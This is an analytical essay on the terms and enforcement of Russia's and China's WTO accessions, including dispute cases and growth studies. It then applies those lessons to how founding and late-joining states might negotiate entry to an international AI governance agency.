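| Government purchasing | Separate agreement, optional | Negotiate entry to that agreement within four years |
| Tariffs on computers and similar goods | Agreement to abolish them, optional | Abolish them |
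| Timber exports | Export taxes generally allowed | Export quotas, with taxes of 13 to 15 percent |
| Local parts in cars | Requirements to use them banned | Existing scheme may continue until 2018 |

The United States and the EU had complained that cheap gas gave Russian steelmakers and other heavy energy users an unfair advantage. David Tarr, a former World Bank economist, told the Carnegie panel that the demands on Russia were not unusual overall, except for those on gas pricing.

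The timber terms mattered most to Finland, whose mills depend on Russian logs. Russia had introduced export duties on raw timber in 2007 to favour its own mills, and planned to raise them from 25 to 80 percent. It gave up the increase after intense negotiations with the EU.

Russia got better terms on cars than the rules would suggest. Since 2005 it had charged lower duties on imported components to carmakers that used at least 30 percent local content, and in 2011 it raised the requirement to 60 percent. Fean reports that Russia held out for a 17-year transition, when even the least developed countries normally got no more than seven years. Russia could keep the scheme for about six years after joining, and it promised to compensate the EU for lost exports of car parts.

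Russia also refused to let foreign banks open branches, which would have been outside its central bank's control, so they may only set up subsidiaries. Tarr pointed out that the United States had demanded access for foreign banks from every other applicant that was not a least developed country. Russia's trade-distorting farm subsidies were capped at $9 billion a year, falling to $4.4 billion by 2018. It was paying less than $9 billion at the time, so the initial ceiling required no cuts.

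ITC, a joint agency of the United Nations and the WTO, puts Russia's average tariff ceiling at 7.8 percent. Kazakhstan accepted a lower ceiling of 6.9 percent three years later, although its market is much smaller. This does not fit Pelc's finding that countries with more to offer have to concede more. One explanation is that Russia could wait without much harm, and its partners knew it. OSW judged that Russia had been fairly successful in protecting its markets. So although Russia made the most commitments of any country in the table, it did not accept the harshest terms.

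*The 2012 WTO accession of Russia*, a chapter on the country's negotiating experience, describes accession as "tough, demanding and complex, with no clear rules". It advises applicants to decide in advance what they will not give up and to plan the end of the negotiation early. It also warns that a big power can't avoid political burdens when it joins an international organization.

### Entry without full relations

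When ministers invited Russia to join in December 2011, the United States did not object to its admission but declined to apply the WTO agreements to it. Article XIII of the WTO's founding treaty allows this refusal, called non-application. Either an existing member or the newcomer can refuse, and an existing member must give notice before ministers approve the terms of entry. The refusal must cover all the general agreements.

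The American problem was the Jackson-Vanik amendment, a 1974 law that made normal tariffs for communist countries depend on whether they let their citizens emigrate. Russia had met the condition since 1994, and the United States charged normal tariffs on its goods. But the president had to confirm Russia's compliance to Congress twice a year, and the WTO requires members to give one another most-favoured-nation treatment without conditions. Unless Congress changed the law, the United States would have been breaking WTO rules from the day Russia joined.

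Russia became a member on 22 August 2012. For the next four months, it had WTO obligations to other members but not to the United States, because both governments had filed notices of non-application. American exporters had no right under the WTO to the tariff ceilings their government had spent years negotiating, and neither country could bring a WTO case against the other. Congress passed the law needed to end this arrangement by large majorities in November and December, and both governments withdrew their notices on 21 December.

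The GATT had a similar provision, and several members used it against Japan. The United States had pressed for Japan's entry and offered tariff cuts to countries that lowered their tariffs on Japanese goods. Japan joined in 1955, but some members that had approved its entry denied it most-favoured-nation treatment for several years because they feared its exports.

Non-application lets a government accept a new member without blocking everyone else, but that government gives up its own WTO rights against the new member. The United States gave up those rights only briefly. If Georgia had used non-application, it would not have needed a veto, but Russia would have had no reason to negotiate over the border.

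## What became of the extra commitments after entry

From the day it joins, a new member owes its accession commitments to every other member that applies the agreements to it. Paragraph 1.2 of China's protocol makes the protocol "an integral part" of the WTO's founding agreement, so any member can bring a dispute over a special commitment as it can over a general rule. A panel, usually of three people, hears the case, and either side could appeal until the Appellate Body stopped functioning. Members adopt the result unless all of them, including the winner, object. If the losing government doesn't comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs.

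Paragraph 1.2 does not explain how the special commitments fit with the general agreements, and this mattered most for exceptions. GATT Article XX lets a member depart from GATT rules for certain purposes, such as protecting public morals, health or exhaustible natural resources. But China made its promises on trading rights and export taxes in the protocol, not in the GATT. WTO judges decided that Article XX covered one of these promises but not the other.

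### Books and films

China kept most of its promise to let all companies import and export. In July 2004 it replaced case-by-case approval of traders with simple registration. Before China joined the WTO, about 35,000 Chinese companies could import or export goods. In 2020, 531,000 companies did so, some of them foreign-owned.

However, only selected state-owned companies could import books, newspapers, films and recordings. Qin (2011), in *Pushing the Limits of Global Governance*, explains that these companies also did much of the censorship. Their managers answered to the government, which could change the censorship criteria at any time without publishing them. The protocol's list of imports reserved for state traders includes no cultural products. Qin thinks the Chinese negotiators neglected to add them, perhaps because they took the exclusion for granted, as they did for weapons.

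The United States brought the case known as China–Publications in April 2007. Since cultural products were not on the list, the panel easily found a breach. China argued in its defence that the restrictions were necessary to protect public morals, one of the purposes listed in Article XX.

WTO panels judge whether a measure is "necessary" by weighing how important its purpose is, how much it contributes to that purpose and how it affects trade. They also ask whether the government could reasonably use a less restrictive measure. The United States did not dispute that censorship served public morals, so the deciding issue was who could import. The panel was not persuaded that importers had to be state-owned. It had no evidence that the system reduced imports, which had grown between 2002 and 2006, but the system completely shut out private and foreign importers. The panel also accepted the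 American proposal that the government could review the content itself, which would allow anyone to import.

The panel had assumed without deciding that Article XX applied, because China would lose either way. In December 2009 the Appellate Body upheld the panel's main findings and ruled that China was entitled to use the public morals defence in Article XX, although the defence failed. It held that the opening words of the trading-rights clause, which preserve "China's right to regulate trade in a manner consistent with the WTO Agreement", connected the clause to the GATT's exceptions.

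China had until 19 March 2011 to comply. That day it dropped the rule that importers of publications and recordings had to be wholly state-owned. But importers still needed government approval and now had to show that they could review content. Qin judged in April 2011 that China had not complied. Qin also doubted that it would, because if China set up a central censorship office, foreign companies would soon demand that it explain its refusals. The two governments settled the dispute over cinema films separately in 2012, when China agreed to admit 14 foreign films a year on top of its quota of 20 and to give their producers a larger share of the revenue.

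### Raw materials and rare earths

The next major case, China–Raw Materials, concerned export restrictions on nine materials, including bauxite, coke, magnesium and zinc. The United States, the European Union and Mexico complained that China used export taxes and quotas to keep these materials in the country. China replied that it was conserving natural resources and protecting health, two purposes listed in Article XX.

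China's export quotas broke a GATT rule that binds every member, so China could try to justify them under Article XX. It failed because it had not restricted its own industries' use of the materials in the same way. China could not use Article XX to defend its export taxes, because they broke only paragraph 11.3 of its protocol, which allows such taxes on only 84 products and caps their rates.

The Appellate Body held that Article XX did not apply to paragraph 11.3. That paragraph allows charges that conform to GATT Article VIII, which covers customs fees, but it does not mention Article XX and has no opening phrase like the one in the trading-rights clause. The judges thought it reasonable to assume that members would have said so if they had wanted the Article XX exceptions to apply. Members adopted the ruling in February 2012.

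In *The Predicament of China's "WTO-Plus" Obligation to Eliminate Export Duties* (2012), Qin calls it irrational that the exceptions in Article XX apply even to the most-favoured-nation rule but not to China's promise on export taxes. This made the promise the most "sacred" obligation in the WTO. Qin argues that the judges should have read it in the context of the whole agreement, as the general law of treaties requires. Qin had already called for such an approach in *The Challenge of Interpreting 'WTO-PLUS' Provisions* (2010).

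Qin also doubts that the words were left out on purpose. Many governments with different interests check a draft in a general trade round, but an applicant negotiates alone against all the members. China also had little legal experience at the time. Qin thinks that if anyone had asked whether the exceptions should apply, China would have said yes and nobody would have objected.

Ukraine's terms support this. The export tax commitments in its working party report of January 2008 refer expressly to Article XX, so members were willing to accept the exception when it was in the draft. The Appellate Body could answer that the report also shows how easily negotiators could have added the words to China's terms. But Ukraine's text was written more than six years after China's, so it is a poor guide to what negotiators intended in 2001.

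The disagreement made little difference to the result. The panel had also tested the export taxes under Article XX, assuming it applied, and China failed. The ruling would matter more for a government that restricted its own consumers as strictly as foreign buyers, because it would still lose under the same clause.

In March 2012, soon after members adopted the ruling, the United States, the European Union and Japan brought an almost identical case over rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China produced nearly all of the world's supply. In China–Rare Earths, the panel again refused to apply Article XX to the export taxes, although one of its three members disagreed. It also found that the quotas served industrial policy more than conservation. China appealed on how its protocol related to the general agreements. In August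 2014 the Appellate Body upheld the panel's result, but said that judges must examine each clause of a protocol in its context and that a clause does not always need to refer expressly to the GATT for Article XX to apply.

China abolished the quotas in January 2015 and the export taxes that May. This was a clear but narrow success for enforcement. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, citing national security. Paragraph 11.3 covers export taxes, so it does not apply to licences, and the GATT has a separate exception for security.

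Like China's other special rules, paragraph 11.3 is very hard to amend. In October 2026 Norway's ambassador, Petter Ølberg, described the members as "stuck" in their efforts to revive negotiations of any kind, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026). Russia avoided this problem by putting its export-tax commitments in its goods schedule, where it can renegotiate them and invoke the general exceptions. Where negotiators wrote a commitment therefore affected how strictly it bound the new member.

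### The terms with end dates

Three of China's special terms were temporary: the safeguard against its exports, the yearly review and the anti-dumping method. The first two ended on time.

Members used the safeguard less than its loose conditions allowed. Under President George W. Bush, the US International Trade Commission found in four cases that Chinese goods were disrupting the American market, but Bush refused to restrict imports in any of them. In September 2009, after a complaint by the steelworkers' union, President Barack Obama imposed an additional tariff of 35 percent on Chinese car and light-truck tyres. The tariff fell to 30 percent in the second year and 25 percent in the third.

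China challenged the tyre tariffs and lost, both before the panel in 2010 and on appeal in 2011. The tariffs ended in September 2012. American imports of Chinese tyres had fallen sharply, but imports from other countries had risen, so part of the benefit went to foreign competitors rather than American factories. An ordinary safeguard, which applies to imports from all members, would have limited this shift.

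The safeguard expired in December 2013. Congress had written the same 12-year limit into American law, so the United States could not keep using the safeguard without passing a new law.

The yearly review of China ended in 2011. China had a seat on the General Council, which decides by consensus, so it could have blocked any recommendation addressed to it. Since 2011, members have examined China only in the ordinary trade policy reviews, which became more frequent as its trade grew.

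Governments still disagree about the anti-dumping method. Section 15 of China's accession protocol required importing members to use Chinese prices if the producers proved that market conditions prevailed. A separate subparagraph allowed members to use another method if the producers did not prove this, and only that subparagraph expired on 11 December 2016.

China argued that surrogate prices had lost their legal basis on that date. The United States and the European Union replied that the rest of section 15 remained in force, and that the general rules also let them reject prices distorted by the state. China's reading gives the end date a clear purpose, since it would have been strange to negotiate an expiry that changed nothing. The American and European reading fits the wording, which ends only one subparagraph of the section.

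China filed cases against the United States and the European Union on 12 December 2016, the day after the expiry. Only the case against the European Union reached a panel. The US trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, called it the "most serious litigation matter" the United States had at the WTO. In June 2019 the panel suspended its work at China's request. China gave no official reason, but Gao reports speculation that a confidential draft of the ruling had gone against China, or that the request was linked to the American decision to suspend an intellectual property case against China. Under WTO rules a panel loses its authority once its work has been suspended for 12 months, so the case lapsed in June 2020 without a ruling.

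Meanwhile, the European Union changed its law in December 2017. It no longer lists China as a non-market economy, but it may use outside prices for any country where it finds "significant distortions". The United States still classifies China as a non-market economy. American law contained an end date for the safeguard but none for using outside prices, so China would have had to enforce the expiry through a dispute, and it abandoned the attempt.

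### Disputes without an Appellate Body

The Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019 because members appoint its judges by consensus and the United States has refused to agree to new appointments. On 24 November 2026 the United States rejected, for the 102nd time, a proposal to start filling the vacancies, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Colombia had made the proposal on behalf of 132 members.

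The United States argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The other side answers that members have a duty to fill vacancies as they arise, and that they can discuss reform while the body operates.

A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body with no judges. Members can't adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so the ruling has no legal force. China and the European Union have agreed to use an interim appeal arrangement in disputes with each other, but the United States has not joined it. The European Union can therefore enforce China's commitments more easily than the United States, which brought all three cases on books, raw materials and rare earths.

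In January 2026 a WTO panel ruled for China in a dispute over four American energy tax credits. The Office of the US Trade Representative responded that the existing rules were "inadequate" to deal with excess capacity in industries such as energy technology (USTR 2026). If the United States appeals a ruling like this one, China cannot obtain a binding decision either.

Panels can still help governments negotiate. In July 2026 a panel issued its report on Türkiye's measures against Chinese electric vehicles. In November China and Türkiye asked members to delay adopting the report until 17 December so that they could keep looking for a settlement.

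### American and Chinese accounts of compliance

American and Chinese officials describe China's 25 years of membership very differently. In its report for 2024, USTR (2025) concluded that China "still embraces a state-directed, non-market approach to the economy and trade". In October 2026 a senior US trade official accused China of seeking global dominance in entire industrial sectors, according to The Star's *US criticises China’s WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026).

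Chinese officials present the same years as a success. At an anniversary event China held in Geneva on 25 November 2026, the trade negotiator Li Chenggang said that China had used accession to deepen its reforms, and that respect for the rules was the basis for joining the world economy. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, called China a model for other developing members, according to the Xinhua report *中国加入世贸组织25周年高级别对话会在日内瓦举行* (焦, 2026). China also publishes reports on American compliance. In the 2025 edition, it accused the United States of bullying and of double standards in industrial policy, according to CGTN's *China issues 2025 report on U.S. WTO compliance* (2025).

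Neither government is a neutral judge, but some of the promises are easy to check. China cut its average tariff to about 10 percent by 2005, as it had promised, and to 7.5 percent by 2020. By its own count, the central government revised or repealed more than 2,300 laws and regulations. China's record on disclosure is worse. Members must regularly report their subsidies to the WTO, but China reported none by local governments until July 2016, more than 14 years after it joined.

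The specific concerns listed in the USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) include technology transfer, export restraints, state-owned enterprises, the chance to comment on new measures, and the translation of trade laws. China accepted special obligations on all these subjects in 2001. The report contains American complaints, not rulings, but it suggests that the extra commitments did not settle the issues that had led members to demand them.

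In one annual report, USTR conceded that the "vast majority" of the harm was due to China's state-led economic system and "not to China's periodic non-compliance with existing WTO rules", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*. This is odd, because China had promised in its protocol to let markets set most prices and to keep out of state companies' commercial decisions. If officials broke those promises, the harm would come from non-compliance.

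The likely explanation is that such promises are hard to enforce. A complainant can win a case about an export tax by producing the tax schedule, but to show that officials influenced a company's purchases, it would need evidence of conversations that leave no public record. The European Union complained in June 2018 that China's rules on technology transfer violated both its protocol and the general agreements, but no panel ever ruled on the complaint. China's 2020 investment law banned officials from forcing such transfers, though unofficial hints are still hard to prove.

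On the anniversary of the decision to admit China, a US congressional commission wrote that "years of engagement and pressure failed to change Beijing's approach". *Shanghai signs deals, Washington signs sanctions* (2026), an opinion article in the state-run Global Times, replied that China's imports had grown by 23.6 percent in the first ten months of 2026. Both claims may be true, since a country can import more without reducing the state's role in its economy.

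### Russia after 2012

Russia had been a member for less than ten years when its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 disrupted its trade relations with many other members. Before that, its record of keeping its entry commitments was mixed. In 2016 a panel found that it had charged duties above its new tariff ceilings on paper, palm oil and other goods. Soon after joining, it imposed a recycling fee on imported cars, and it extended the fee to domestic producers after the European Union and Japan complained. Russia applied to join the agreement on government purchasing in 2016, within the four years it had promised, but has not become a party.

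After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States, the European Union, Canada, Japan and others withdrew most-favoured-nation treatment from Russia, citing their security interests. This took away the main benefit Russia had negotiated for 19 years to get. The United States still monitors Russia's compliance with its WTO commitments, and USTR lists a report on them among its publications for 2026.

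### Did demanding terms help the entrants?

Brotto and colleagues' estimate of 1.5 percentage points of extra growth is the most direct test of whether strict terms help the new member's economy, but it depends on an indirect measure of reform.

The index for each applicant and year is the number of questions the applicant has answered so far, divided by the total it had answered when it joined. It rises from 0 to 1 during the talks and returns to 0 after entry. Viet Nam, for example, had answered about a third of its questions by July 1999, so its index was about 0.34.

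They then relate this index to annual growth in income per person in 150 economies between 1951 and 2019. The regression controls for investment, trade, the previous year's income, lasting differences between countries and events that affected all countries in the same year. The coefficient on the index is 0.027, so growth is 2.7 percentage points higher when an applicant has answered all its questions than when it has answered none. Multiplying 2.7 by the index's average value of 0.56 gives the 1.5 points.

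This coefficient is significant only at the 10 percent level. If the negotiations had no effect on growth, chance alone would produce an estimate this far from zero in somewhat fewer than one in ten samples. Economists usually prefer a limit of one in 20. With a standard error of 0.015, the 95 percent range for the average effect runs from just below zero to about 3.2 points.

A larger problem is that answers may not measure reforms. An index of this kind would count Comoros's 2020 reply defending its rice monopoly as progress. The index also measures how far each applicant has advanced through its own list of questions, so it doesn't show how much members demanded. Ecuador answered 111 questions and Viet Nam 3,511, yet both end with a score of 1.

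Brotto and colleagues offer some evidence for the connection. During the talks, their index rises with separate measures of reform in trade, finance and product markets, and with the quality of regulation. It shows no relationship with labour-market reform or most other measures of governance, which is what one would expect if the subjects the WTO covers were driving the changes. But many of these countries were leaving central planning and would have reformed trade and finance in the same years anyway. Brotto and colleagues accept that the pattern does not prove causation.

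Dividing the entrants into halves gives a better idea of whether stricter scrutiny brought more growth:

| Entrants divided by | Extra growth, upper half | Extra growth, lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Length of talks (longer or shorter) | 2.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Number of questions (more or fewer) | 2.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Date of entry (later or earlier) | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |

All three comparisons show a difference in the same direction, although the one based on the number of questions is not significant even at the 10 percent level. Countries that joined later also tended to have longer talks and more questions, so the comparisons are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

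They also estimate that economies negotiating to join the GATT, where the terms were much lighter, grew 1.3 points faster during their talks, nearly the same as the 1.5 points for the WTO. This weakens the case for strict terms. Governments may apply when they have already decided to open their economies, and grow faster for that reason whatever existing members ask of them.

The paper's statistical checks deal with only part of this problem. One check replaces each applicant's index with that of the entrant nearest to it in distance or accession date, and gives similar coefficients of 0.022 to 0.026. This removes some effects of a country's own politics, but neighbours that joined at about the same time, such as the former Soviet republics, often went through the same recovery. Another check assigns the index to random countries, and the effect disappears, as it should. But assigning random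 accession years gives a coefficient of -0.020, which is also significant at the 10 percent level. A false index should have no effect, so this result is a reason not to rely heavily on that level of significance.

Tang and Wei's earlier study compared growth before and after entry instead of tracking the talks. In Brotto and colleagues' summary, states that had made commitments grew faster for about five years after accession, which left their economies permanently 20 percent larger. A 2021 update, written by three of the IMF study's four authors, added 17 entrants and put the gain at 30 percent. These are very large effects for a trade agreement.

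The evidence on trade is consistent with this. Allee and Scalera found gains in trade after rigorous accessions, and Brotto and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Dutt with a similar result for developing economies. A link between strict terms and trade is easier to explain than one with growth, since a country that cuts its tariffs further will usually import more. But these studies compare whole packages of terms, so they can't show that any particular demand was useful.

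Strict terms can also fail if a government later finds them too hard to keep. The political scientists Jeffrey Kucik and Krzysztof Pelc call this over-commitment, and argue that the entrants that made the deepest concessions were more likely to backslide by protecting their producers in other ways. As with growth, the cause is hard to isolate. Incumbents press hardest on the industries that a government most wants to protect, so the government might have given those industries new protection under milder terms too. If Kucik and Pelc are right, incumbents that push for the lowest possible tariff may get less market access than if they had accepted a promise the new member could keep.

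## What founders and late joiners of an AI agency would bargain over

No international agency yet checks or enforces rules on advanced AI, so no government has had to negotiate to join one. Two AI treaties have rules on who may join, and there are proposals for stricter agreements. What founders and late joiners would exchange has to be inferred from past trade negotiations and from who controls what a newcomer would want.

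### How states join the AI bodies of 2026

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries became founding members by signing its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) counted 38 founding members in November, so the states that signed two weeks later evidently count as founders too. China had just become the first founding member to approve the agreement, and the organization was still preparing to start work.

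Joining WAICO has been easy so far. Any state can join, and a Council makes the decisions, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Its list of the first 37 members includes Algeria, Ethiopia, Iran and Uzbekistan, none of which has managed to join the WTO, although Uzbekistan applied 32 years ago. Georgia held up Russia's WTO entry for years, but it signed the WAICO agreement two weeks after Russia did. The United States, Japan and the members of the European Union are not on the list.

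WAICO is probably open to new members because they have little to give up. Its main functions are to harmonize technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. None of this obviously requires a government to restrain its AI developers or admit inspectors. A state that signs now is in much the same position as a former colony that entered the GATT before 1995. It concedes little to join, though it may face more rules later, along with every other member.

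Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, sorted 15 AI bodies and agreements by how they admit members. Four were open to all states and four screened members by shared values, while the rest were regional, clubs or selective in other ways. They also scored each one from 0 to 5, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. On these scores, the open ones average 2 and those that screen by values average 3.5. WAICO would score higher now than it did in June, before the signing. Still, the pattern resembles the GATT's history, in which entry became harder as the institution grew stronger.

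The Council of Europe, an organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, restricts entry to its AI convention much more tightly. The convention commits parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The 46 members, the European Union and 11 other states that helped to write the text, including the United States and Japan, can join without an invitation. Any other state must be invited, and the Council of Europe (2025) explains the process. The government normally sends a letter, the Council's staff consult all members and parties, and a committee examines the request. Every party to the convention must then consent. An invitation is valid for five years, and a state from outside the organization must help pay for monitoring once it joins.

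The Council of Europe can invite such states only after the convention enters into force. In mid-2026, Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 20 signatories, only one ratification (by the European Union), and no date of entry into force.

Unlike Article XII of the WTO's founding treaty, the convention's accession clause does not mention terms to be agreed. A late joiner accepts the same text as everyone else. But each party has a veto, so any of them could ask for something in return for its consent. An obvious demand would concern private companies, since the convention lets each party choose how to deal with them. The European Union and Norway have declared that they will apply its principles to companies, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". A party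 could withhold its consent until an applicant chose the first, stricter option, much as WTO members pressed Russia over the optional agreement on government purchasing.

### Proposals for stricter rules

Neither treaty has the stated aim of limiting how powerful an AI system a country may build. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would set such a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that believes AI far more capable than humans would threaten human survival.

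The draft measures AI training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule could apply to a university's computer cluster. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Members would have to restrict some AI research.

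The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council could add states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development", but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. The agreement would encourage other states to join by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that stayed out could face economic sanctions.

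The same limits would affect countries differently. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the proposed maximum, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. The draft stops new training but allows people to keep using current AI, so countries that already had such models would keep them, while others could no longer train their own. GATT parties could similarly keep their older laws.

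The United Nations wants a broader agreement. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

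A smaller group of founders, with others joining later, seems more likely than every government taking part from the start. A year is very little time to bring in every government, since the Uruguay Round took eight. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so someone else will have to pursue the idea.

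### What takes the place of market access

WTO members don't have to produce anything new for a newcomer, because the tariffs it receives already exist. An AI agency has no such ready-made benefit, so its founders would have to decide what membership provides and whether they could withdraw it:

| Benefit | Who controls it | Could founders withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chip companies and the governments that license exports | New deliveries, but hardly chips already delivered |
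| Rented computing power | Owners of data centres | Yes, at once |
| Closed AI models | Their developers | Yes, at once |
| Open AI models | Anyone who has downloaded them | No |
| Acceptance of AI products | Governments of the countries that buy them | Yes |
| A vote on the rules | The members together | Only as the treaty allows |

Most applicants would probably want computing power. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies set up shared regional pools of the chips used for AI. But companies own much of the world's supply. According to the United Nations, private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in one year, and public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was tiny by comparison. Founding governments would have to pay for the computing power they promised or persuade companies to provide it.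 They would also have to ration it, because two countries can't use the same chip at the same time.

Governments already trade access to chips for favours. The United States relaxed its restrictions on AI chips for the United Arab Emirates after the country's support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline alongside MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. A state that can get chips this way has less reason to accept an agency's terms. The agency could use chips as an inducement only if the governments that license them stopped making separate deals, which would require Washington to give up a useful tool of foreign policy.

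Founders would be wise to offer rented computing power instead of chips, because they could cut off access if a member broke the rules. Applicants would prefer the chips for the same reason. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI "on its own terms", which is hard to do on computers that another government can switch off.

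Access to AI models is a weaker incentive to join. Developers can refuse to serve customers in a country outside the agency, but people there can download open models, and nobody can take those back. The best closed models would still attract applicants if they were clearly better, so the founders' advantage would depend on how far open models lagged behind. That gap could change several times during a long accession.

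The closest counterpart to a low tariff is acceptance of a country's AI products in other members' markets. The European Union applies its AI Act to companies that put AI systems on its market. An agency could inspect a member's safety regime once, and the other members could then admit that country's AI products without repeating the checks. This acceptance would matter a great deal to countries with AI companies but very little to others. The arrangement could also conflict with trade law. A WTO member outside the agency could complain that its AI services were treated worse than those of agency members, and the founders would have to rely on an exception, such as the one for security.

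Giving late joiners a vote takes nothing from the founders at first but may cause them problems later. In the WTO, every new member gets the same veto as the founders, even over reviews of its own conduct. Scher and colleagues avoid this by proposing that a small council make the decisions. Late joiners would then follow rules they could not block, so the other benefits of membership would matter more.

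An applicant's safety promises would also differ from tariff cuts because they benefit every country without a most-favoured-nation rule. If an applicant agrees with one founder to limit training runs, every other country is safer too, including those outside the agency. If a second founder insists on inspections of data centres and a third on controls over chip sales, the applicant has to accept all three demands to join. Demands would therefore accumulate, much as the lowest tariffs do in a merged WTO schedule.

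### When a further demand is worth the delay

WTO members could keep asking Comoros about its rice monopoly because the monopoly did them little harm while they waited. Delay may be more dangerous for an AI agency's founders. While a state with advanced AI stays outside the agency, its systems remain unregulated, and an accident or attack there could hurt people everywhere.

Let *E* be the harm that the founders suffer in each year the outsider stays out. They are considering one further demand, which is worth *X* to them in total but would prolong the talks by *T* years. The demand pays only if *X* is greater than *E* × *T*. In trade, *E* is mainly the business that exporters lose each year. These figures are invented:

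| | Trade | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the demand, *X* | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Harm per year of delay, *E* | $0.1 billion | $5 billion |
| Added delay, *T* | 2 years | 2 years |
| Cost of the delay, *E* × *T* | $0.2 billion | $10 billion |
| Net result for the founders | Gain of $0.8 billion | Loss of $6 billion |
| Longest delay worth accepting | 10 years | About 10 months |

The $5 billion could represent a one in 1,000 chance each year that the outsider's AI causes $5 trillion in damage. Nobody knows the real probability, and the result depends heavily on it. If the chance were one in 10,000, *E* would be $0.5 billion and the same demand would be worth up to eight years of delay.

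The calculation treats the founders as one government, but under a consensus rule each can hold out alone. Suppose 50 founders share the harm from delay equally, at $0.1 billion each per year. A two-year delay then costs each founder $0.2 billion and the group $10 billion. A founder that would gain $0.3 billion from a demand of its own has a reason to insist on it, even if doing so causes the delay. Individual founders may therefore cause a delay even when AI is dangerous enough that the founders as a group would lose from it.

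Some founders might want the delay, because Neumayer's argument about rival exporters also applies to AI companies. If a founder's developers compete with the applicant's for customers in other countries, the founder's developers may gain from every year the applicant lacks chips or approved products. The founder has to weigh that gain against its small share of the common risk.

The simple rule also overstates the cost of waiting, because membership would not remove all of the harm. Suppose the outsider causes $5 billion of expected harm a year, and would cause $2 billion as a member on the terms it has already accepted. Each year of delay then costs the founders $3 billion. Suppose also that stricter terms would reduce the harm to $1 billion a year but take two more years to negotiate. The founders would lose $6 billion by waiting and then save an extra $1 billion a year, so waiting would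 benefit them only if the stricter terms kept saving that amount for more than six years after the outsider joined.

If all the harms in this example were ten times as large, the answer would still be six years. A greater danger makes the delay more harmful, but it also makes the stricter terms more valuable in the same proportion. The case for haste is therefore strongest when the further demand is commercial, such as better access for a founder's companies. When the demand is about safety, the case depends more on how long the term would remain useful. Six years is a long time for a rule tied to a particular kind of chip or amount of training, but a general right to inspect might last that long. Haste also makes more sense if most of the danger lies in the next few years or if the harm would be irreversible.

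### When a member does more harm than an outsider

All this assumes that a state does less harm inside the agency than outside. That may be wrong for a government that can't or won't enforce the rules, because membership might give it chips and models it couldn't otherwise get. Suppose its expected harm would rise from $5 billion a year outside to $6 billion inside. Each year of delay then saves the founders $1 billion, and they should keep the state out until it accepts better terms or becomes able to carry them out.

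A weak member could also damage the agency. If members accept one another's AI products without further checks, a careless regulator in one country can let unsafe systems into all of them. Developers would have a reason to move to that country. If the member had a veto, it could block stricter rules or an investigation of its own conduct. Later applicants might demand the lenient terms it received.

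Admitting a state is most dangerous when it has little advanced AI of its own but would receive a lot of computing power on joining. If a country already trains leading models, the founders' chips add less, while inspections and limits could reduce the risk considerably. The danger also depends largely on what the founders hand over, since a member that gets rented computing power and no veto can do less damage than one that gets its own chips and a full vote.

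Strict terms would not solve the problem either. A promise about secret research could be as hard to check as China's promise about its state companies, and might give an AI agency's members a false sense of security. Scher and colleagues would verify their research restrictions through means including interviews and whistleblowers, which seems harder than counting chips.

### A state with frontier developers

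The United States and China are the countries most likely to matter as late joiners. If American allies founded an agency without China, or if WAICO adopted strict rules without the United States, the missing country would be the most important late joiner.

A state with leading AI developers would attract the heaviest demands because it has the most to regulate, much like the WTO applicants with the most to offer in Pelc's study. But it could resist those demands better than China could in 2001, because the founders would lose much more by keeping it waiting. It could reasonably expect a seat on the governing council and the same rules as the founders. It would also want protection for commercial and military secrets, since verification could leak sensitive information, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

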